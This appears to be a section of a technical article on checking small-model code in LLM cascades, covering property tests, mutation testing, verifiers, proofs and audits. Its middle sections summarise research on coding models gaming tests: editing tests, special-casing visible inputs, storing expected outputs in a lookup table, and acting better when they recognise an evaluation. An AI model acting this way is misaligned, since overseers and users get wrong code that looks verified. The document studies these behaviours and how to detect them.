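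In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured overfitting on 998 faulty programs that students had submitted in a beginners' course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests, one written by the instructor and the other mostly generated from a correct solution. The repair tools GenProg and RSRepair (under its original name, TrpAutoRepair) used the instructor's tests to find patches. The median patch passed all of those tests but only 75 per cent of the other set. On programs that already passed most of the tests, the tools were more likely to break something than to fix it.

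The students' own fixes overfit too, and the tools did no worse than the students. The students never saw the instructor's tests, but they could submit as often as they liked, learning only how many tests had passed each time. Some of their errors were surely ordinary mistakes, though repeated scores can also lead someone to fit their code to tests they haven't seen.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

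When a language model's program passes the tests but is wrong, it's often hard to tell whether the model misunderstood the task or fitted the code to the tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making the tests contradict the task. They had a model alter the tests for 103 LiveCodeBench problems and 349 issues from SWE-bench Verified. One version changed a single expected output, and the other added an assertion that contradicted an existing one. In the digits task, the first version might require 312 for the digits 2, 3 and 1, while the second would require both 321 and 312.

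Models were told to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A program that passed had therefore not followed the task. By default, models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times.

GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench issues with one altered output. On the issues with a contradiction, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent and o3 49 per cent, while GPT-4.1 rarely passed. Models fitted code to the tests far less often on the short LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 per cent of those with one altered output. More capable models generally fitted code to the tests more often, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did so less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

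Small changes to the setting made a large difference:

| Change | Tasks (contradictory version) | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
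| An option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions instead of one | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

Both the loose and strict instructions told models not to modify the tests. The strict ones also asked models to look for faulty tests and to stop if they found one. The option to ask for a person helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than it helped the OpenAI models.

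Hiding the tests reduced the rate to nearly zero, but models also solved fewer of the original, unaltered issues. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored most of that lost performance. Read-only access worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly passed by editing the tests, but it did not stop models from writing code that treats the tested inputs as special cases, which OpenAI's models did more often.

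Zhong and colleagues also asked two Claude models to look for this behaviour in records of the attempts. The Claude models caught 86 to 89 per cent of cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench, where the model that wrote the code could give a plausible reason for matching the faulty test.

The tasks left no honest way to pass, so these rates show what a model tends to do when the task and the tests conflict, not how often models exploit tests in ordinary work.

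### Measurements of current models

Developers now train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and they often reward passing tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark by Thaman in which this kind of training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports how often the model in training went beyond what the task supplied to try to find the answer, a correct solution or the hidden tests. A second model flagged such attempts in roughly 20 per cent of Mythos 5.1's episodes on tasks also given to recent models, whose rates ran up to 28 per cent. But on a large group of coding tasks, only about 0.06 per cent of episodes earned a reward this way, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 per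 cent for earlier Claude models. The low success rate is probably due in good part to how well the answers were protected. The measure leaves out code that special-cases visible tests, so an operator can't use it to estimate how much fitted code a cascade would accept.

Evaluations designed to tempt a model give much higher rates. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model exploited 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems, and 20.0 per cent when it was instructed not to. Both rates were lower than those of earlier Claude models.

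The newest models may do better still, though the evidence is thin. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports tentative early results from a few days' work on an unfinished benchmark of tasks that tempt models to take forbidden shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in about 10 per cent of runs, against about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. But on one task, adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its benchmark results will understate how often it takes shortcuts when working for a user.

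OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an improvement on a related problem. On difficult or impossible security tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This result may not carry over to coding tests, because staying within a permitted target is different from writing code that does the task instead of only passing the tests.

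Models can also take shortcuts when the tests are hidden. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examined frontier models on hard repository tasks scored by hidden tests and found that they tended to obtain the answer instead of working it out. The models differed in how often they did this and how far they went to do it.

### Weaker models and larger programs

A cascade's small model is usually much weaker than the models in these evaluations. Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence about weaker models. They gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a data format reader to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined features in ways the specification required. Nearly all agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones.

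Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the two scores a "reward hacking gap", which makes it sound more deliberate than it was. Few programs in the sample they read contained deliberate exploits. A more typical case, closer to an honest mistake, was a database that passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because each type of query worked alone but failed in combination with others.

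This may explain why weaker models look worse here and stronger models look worse in ImpossibleBench. Building features that work together and finding a way to pass a contradictory test both take skill. A small model may therefore produce more accidental overfitting and fewer elaborate exploits, though neither study tested that directly.

In one deliberate exploit, an agent that had to write a C compiler instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The system kept the table because it had the higher visible score. A cascade that required every test to pass would have rejected both programs and called the large model, but one with a pass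 mark of 90 per cent would have accepted the table.

Adding visible tests for combinations of features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased the gap on the compiler task by 25 points.

### How fitting affects escalation

The earlier analysis of retries assumed that $w$, the chance that an attempt is wrong but passes, stays the same across attempts. If the small model can see the tests and gets repeated feedback from them, $w$ may rise. On the hard task in that example, $w$ was 5 per cent and final accuracy after ten attempts was 43.8 per cent. If seeing the tests raised $w$ to 15 per cent, final accuracy would fall to 19.2 per cent, while the system would record the small model as succeeding on 84 per cent of such tasks.

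Fitting code to the tests is more harmful when the tests are wrong. ImpossibleBench contains such tests by design, and a cascade that relies on self-generated tests will often run into them by accident, because many of those tests have wrong expected outputs. If the small model keeps its correct program, the program fails and the system wastes money on the large model. If the small model changes the program to match the faulty test, the system accepts wrong code. The harm may be small if the change affects only the tested input, but a model that infers the task from the faulty output may get the whole program wrong.

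A pass is still useful evidence. About 80 per cent of the passing changes from leading agents also passed the much stricter *SWE-ABS* tests described earlier, and most of the failures looked like ordinary errors. A cascade can also avoid much of the pressure to fit code to the tests. If the small model works only from the task description and the system runs the tests afterwards, the model has no expected outputs to copy. If the system allows repairs, it can tell the model only that the code failed. Leaving out the details made little difference to the small models in Verma's experiments. The system can also keep the tests where the model can't edit them.

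The option to stop suits a cascade especially well because the system already includes a larger model that can take over the task. When the small model flags a test that contradicts the description, the system can escalate at once instead of retrying the small model.

Nearly all the published rates are for larger models, so an operator still has to find out how the chosen small model behaves. The method from Zhong and colleagues works on any tasks with reliable tests. The operator changes one expected output so that it contradicts the task description, runs the small model with its usual instructions and retries, and counts how often it passes.

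## How can the check be made stronger before a cheap answer is accepted?

Any test that its author hasn't seen will probably expose code fitted to the visible tests. Honest mistakes can be harder to find. Suppose the small model writes this function for the digits task:

```python
def largest(digits):
    ordered = sorted(set(digits), reverse=True)
    return int("".join(str(d) for d in ordered))
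```

The call to `set` removes repeated digits, so the function returns 21 instead of 221 for the digits 2, 2 and 1. If no visible test contains a repeated digit, the cascade accepts the function.

### More inputs, and better ones

A test with the digits 2, 2 and 1 exposes the mistake, but someone has to think of it. Random tests can expose it without anyone anticipating it, since about 70 per cent of lists of five random digits contain a repeat. But they are likely to miss rare cases. A generator of five-digit lists would almost never produce five zeros and would never produce an empty list.

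In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write 69 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Forty-eight of the versions passed 200 random tests. On a million further random inputs, 21 of those 48 failed at least once, most of them on a few hundred inputs. A program that fails on 400 inputs in a million has a 92 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests.

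The most common mistake was using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. One test with a long, flat triangle and a radius limit between the sizes of the two circles would expose this mistake.

Running the code on extra inputs takes little compute, but each input needs a known correct output. Ron and colleagues got these outputs from a reference program, but a cascade rarely has one.

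### Properties instead of expected outputs

A property-based test checks a statement that should be true for every valid input, so nobody has to supply the expected answer for each one. For the digits task, the result should contain exactly the digits in the list, and they should run from highest to lowest. A generator then produces perhaps a hundred lists, and the test checks both properties on each.

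When a list has a repeated digit, the faulty function breaks the rule that the output must contain the same digits as the list. If the test checked only the order of the digits, the function would pass on every list. A carelessly written property can also reject correct code. For the digits 0 and 0, the right answer is the number 0, which the same-digits rule would reject because it has one digit and the list has two.

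*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compared property-based tests with ordinary example tests on 16 HumanEval problems whose official solutions fail the extended tests. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both kinds. Each kind caught 11 of the 16 faults, and together they caught 13. On a Fibonacci problem, the property-based test generated inputs up to 100 and exposed a slow solution, while the examples stopped at 35. On another problem, the generated inputs started at 1, and only the examples included the negative numbers that caused the fault.

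A cascade would do worse than this, because the researchers first removed the invalid tests, which were 5 per cent of the property tests and 10 per cent of the examples. On average, the property tests took 2.5 seconds to run and the examples took 1.0 second, which is little compared with a model call.

Model-written properties can also find faults in mature software. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) applied two tools to ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Forty-four of these duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the rest and fixed 23.

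### Comparing independently written solutions

If a task has one right answer for each input, two programs that disagree can't both be correct. The small model could write the digits function again from scratch. If the new version keeps repeated digits, the two disagree on 2, 2 and 1, which shows that at least one of them is wrong, even if the right answer isn't available.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested this idea with 16 models and ten programs per task. Disagreements among the programs revealed about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model sometimes wrote wrong code. Using 50 programs per task raised the share by only eight percentage points.

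They report no false alarms, but only for the model's work on the task as a whole. A disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong, so a cascade that escalates on every disagreement will sometimes discard a correct program. Two acceptable programs can also disagree if the description is ambiguous, for example about how to handle an empty list.

Comparing programs misses errors that they share. Ron and colleagues found 429 inputs on which two or more versions failed together, when about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently. Changing the agent or the programming language often made no difference, since many pairs of versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Letting three versions vote still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131.

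The extra programs are the main cost. In the earlier worked example, where the large model costs 10, writing and running three small-model programs costs 3.3, compared with 1.1 for one, so the break-even escalation rate falls from 89 to 67 per cent.

### Measuring the tests with deliberate faults

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. A tool makes small changes to a program to produce faulty versions, called mutants, and runs the tests on each. If any test fails on a mutant, the tests have killed it. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) defines the mutation score as the share of mutants killed.

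Changing the sort order in a correct digits function makes it return 123 instead of 321, so the visible test kills that mutant. Adding `set` creates a mutant that survives, which shows that the tests need an input with a repeated digit. Some surviving mutants are harmless because the change doesn't affect the program's behaviour, and someone has to identify these.

A language model that is given the existing tests can write mutants designed to pass them. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) reports verified fault rates of 87.7 per cent on HumanEval and 79.1 per cent on MBPP for mutants made this way. A verified fault is a mutant that passed all the original tests but failed the extended ones.

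A high mutation score doesn't show that the original program is right. If the small model's function already contains `set`, a test that expects 21 for the digits 2, 2 and 1 can help kill mutants and raise the score. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) compared tests from 11 models on 318 faulty Java methods and their corrected versions. When the models were given correct code, those whose tests had higher mutation scores generally caught more real bugs. When they were given faulty code, the score didn't apply, because mutation testing requires every test to pass on the starting program and so excludes the tests that expose the fault.

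An operator can avoid this problem by measuring the tests in advance on tasks with known correct solutions, then using the results to choose which model writes the tests. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), the choice of model affected mutation scores about 3.9 times as much as the choice of prompt, though neither explained much of the variation. The number of runs grows quickly, since 50 mutants and 20 tests can require 1,000.

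### Keeping tests hidden

Hidden tests guard against the fitting described earlier, though the small model may solve fewer tasks if it can't see the examples. They are no better than visible tests at catching the mistake in the function that uses `set`, because that mistake doesn't come from fitting the tests and causes a failure only if a test contains a repeated value.

Each failure reported to the small model gives it information about the tests. A system can limit this by escalating to the larger model after the first hidden failure, before the small model can use the result to revise its code.

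### Giving the tests to a separate verifier

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, combined several of these methods and gave the testing to a separate model session. A builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received a specification and a few visible tests, then wrote a program and its own tests. A verifier, the same model in a fresh conversation, first wrote tests from the specification alone, then read the code and added more, some aimed at surviving mutants. If a test failed, the builder received the input and the wrong behaviour, but not the test itself.

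The experiment used three small Python services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans, and ran each five times. To compare the tests, Sion and April used 46 versions of the services, each with one deliberate fault that the visible tests did not catch.

| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected | Extra tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0 |
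| Verifier, from the specification only | 90.6% | 67,000 |
| Verifier, with the code as well | 93.7% | 76,000 |
| Verifier, specification first and then code | 95.4% | 126,000 |
| The same two steps, using GPT-5.5 | 85.1% | 70,000 |

Most of the difference came from details that the builder had programmed correctly but not tested. For example, in the payments service, a key that prevents duplicate payments had to belong to a user, not to a login session. The builder got this right every time, but its tests never checked it.

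The full verifier did more work than the builder and received mutants that the builder didn't, so its advantage can't be attributed to the fresh conversation alone. The verifier that used only the specification is better evidence for separation, and its advantage was smaller. GPT-5.5, the only model from another provider, did no better than the builder's own tests, but one model isn't enough to separate the effect of independence from that of ability. The builder's programs were also correct in all 15 runs, so the study didn't measure how often a verifier would catch the builder's real mistakes.

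A defect in the test harness, the program that runs the tests, made the verifiers look much less reliable than they were. Python programmers often write one test function and run it with several sets of inputs. The harness called these functions without any inputs, so they crashed on every program, including the correct reference. The defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. If the full verifier's tests had decided whether to accept the code, they would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, and a cascade would have called the large model each time.

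With the harness fixed, the tests still rejected 8 of the 15 correct programs, although fewer than 1 per cent of the full verifier's tests were truly invalid. A few bad tests can do this because a strict check rejects any program that fails a single test. A cascade can catch a defect like the one in the harness by running its checks on known correct programs before relying on them, and by recording separately which tests failed and which could not run.

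### Why similar checks soon stop helping

Checks of the same kind tend to miss the same errors, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent checks. If five independent checks each accepted 30 per cent of wrong programs, only 0.2 per cent of wrong programs would pass all five. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, worked out how much overlap in missed errors matters when a system accepts an answer only if every check passes.

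The earlier Bayes formula still gives the share of accepted answers that are correct, but $m$ is now the share of wrong answers that pass all $k$ checks. The simplest version assumes that no check rejects a correct answer. If the checks are independent, $m$ is $0.3^k$. Han instead lets the chance of acceptance vary between wrong answers, so some are easy to catch and others pass almost every check. The table starts with 500 correct and 500 wrong programs. The correlation between two checks' results on the same wrong program is 0.3, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical.

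| Checks | Wrong programs left, if independent | Wrong programs left, correlation 0.3 | Accepted programs correct, if independent | Accepted programs correct, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 45 | 77 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 14 | 48 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | Over 99.99% | 98.2% |

After five checks, 95.3 per cent of accepted programs would be correct, whereas an operator who assumed the checks were independent would expect 99.8 per cent. Each check removes the errors that are easiest to catch, so the next one accepts a larger share of the wrong programs that reach it. That share is 30 per cent for the first check, 51 per cent for the second and 74 per cent for the fifth.

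If the checks can never catch some errors, adding more checks raises reliability only up to a limit. With half the programs correct and 10 per cent of the errors undetectable, that limit is 91 per cent. If checks also reject correct code, adding more can lower reliability. In one of Han's examples, where each check rejects a third of correct programs on average, reliability peaks at 79 per cent with five checks and falls to 62 per cent with 20.

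Han tested this theoretical model only on synthetic data, so the correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, not a measurement of real code checks. An operator can measure the actual correlation by running two checks on a set of the small model's known errors. If each check accepts 30 per cent of the errors, both would accept about 9 per cent if the checks are independent, or about 15 per cent if their correlation is 0.3.

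Han recommends changing the type of check instead of adding more checks of the same type. Tanaka and colleagues' results fit this advice, since examples and properties together caught two faults that either kind alone would have missed.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification can cover every input. Someone writes the requirement as a precise logical statement, and a person or a model writes a proof that the program meets it. A proof checker, such as those in the programming languages Dafny and Lean, then checks every step. For the digits task, the statement could be that for every non-empty list, the digits of the result are exactly the digits in the list, in descending order. The function with `set` could not pass, because the statement is false for it.

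The proof covers only what the statement requires. If the statement requires descending order but not that every digit be kept, the faulty function meets it and can receive a valid proof. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme version of this problem, found by running an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the system's HumanEval programs, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs contained no statement about what the result should be. Dafny had checked other things, such as that the programs would finish.

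Their own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, which the model also writes. Even then, 11.5 per cent of fully verified programs failed hidden tests on a Rust version of MBPP, and 14.8 per cent failed on a set of contest problems. Incomplete specifications probably caused many of these failures, but faults in the translation or the tests could have caused others.

Proving that a program's output is correct also doesn't show that the program is fast enough. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems. When the researchers converted the solutions to Python and ran the contest's tests, 44 ran out of time, 2 ran out of memory and 6 passed.

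Models have become much better at writing proofs. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude Fable 5 divides the work among copies of itself. The system proved or refuted the required statement in all 189 tasks of VERINA, a benchmark of small programs, and in 597 of 600 tasks drawn from industrial software. It did less well on 2,000 new statements about ordinary Rust programs, proving 52.7 per cent with 30 minutes for each. Some of the rest may be false, so it is unknown how many could have been proved.

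Those tasks supplied the program and the statement. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) required agents to write both the code and the proofs for whole projects from human-reviewed specifications. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3 per cent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of 43 projects. Newer models may do better. Some of the specifications had been wrong, and the researchers found several of the errors only when agents proved that no program could satisfy those specifications.

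A small model probably can't write proofs like these, and paying a frontier model to prove the small model's code correct could easily cost more than having the frontier model write the code itself. A failed proof attempt is only weak evidence that the code is wrong. Formal verification therefore makes most sense for code that many people will rely on, where a mistake would be expensive and someone can review the specification.

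### Auditing accepted answers

An operator can measure false acceptances in use by auditing a random sample of accepted programs. User complaints are not enough, because they miss errors that nobody has noticed. The audit has to be stricter than the original check, with an experienced programmer reading the code and trying new inputs.

If 300 random audits find no error, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 1 per cent of accepted programs are wrong. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean audits in a row would be $0.99^{300}$, or just under 5 per cent. In general, ruling out an error rate of $\epsilon$ or more takes

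$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\epsilon)} \approx \frac{3}{\epsilon}$$

clean audits. Valentin and colleagues use the same formula to decide how many comparisons between programs they need. A single error among the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent.

The limit covers only errors the auditor would recognise, and only the kinds of task in the sample. If payment code makes up 2 per cent of the work, 300 audits will include about six examples of it, far too few to judge it separately.

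### When to escalate an answer that passed

Sometimes it is worth calling the large model even after the small model's code has passed. Let $\epsilon_s$ be the chance that the passing code is wrong, $\epsilon_l$ the chance that the large model's code would be wrong on the same task, $L$ the loss from a wrong answer and $b$ the price of calling the large model. The system should escalate if

$$(\epsilon_s - \epsilon_l)\,L > b$$

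The left side is the expected loss that the large model would prevent. Suppose audits show that 6 per cent of passing programs are wrong, the large model would be wrong on 1 per cent of the same tasks, and a call costs 20 cents. Escalation is then worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than $0.20 / 0.05 = $4.

A mistake in a script that draws a chart for one meeting might waste a dollar's worth of someone's time. The large model would cost 20 cents and prevent an expected loss of 5 cents, so the system should keep the small model's code. An unnoticed mistake in a function that calculates customer refunds might cost $5,000. There, the large model would prevent an expected loss of $250, so the system should use it. The remaining 1 per cent risk still carries an expected loss of $50, which could justify paying someone to review the code.

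The subtraction in the formula matters because a large model can replace correct code with wrong code. In Berlanga's MBPP+ experiment, Sonnet would have broken about as many accepted programs as it fixed. Escalating every passing answer would therefore have wasted money however high the stakes, and only a better check or a better large model could have improved the results.

When a mistake would cost little, audits that find no errors can justify accepting a program without calling the larger model. If at most 1 per cent of accepted programs are wrong, a 20-cent call is worth making only if a mistake would cost more than $20. Skipping the call for the refund function would require an error rate below 0.004 per cent, which would take about 75,000 audits without an error to establish.
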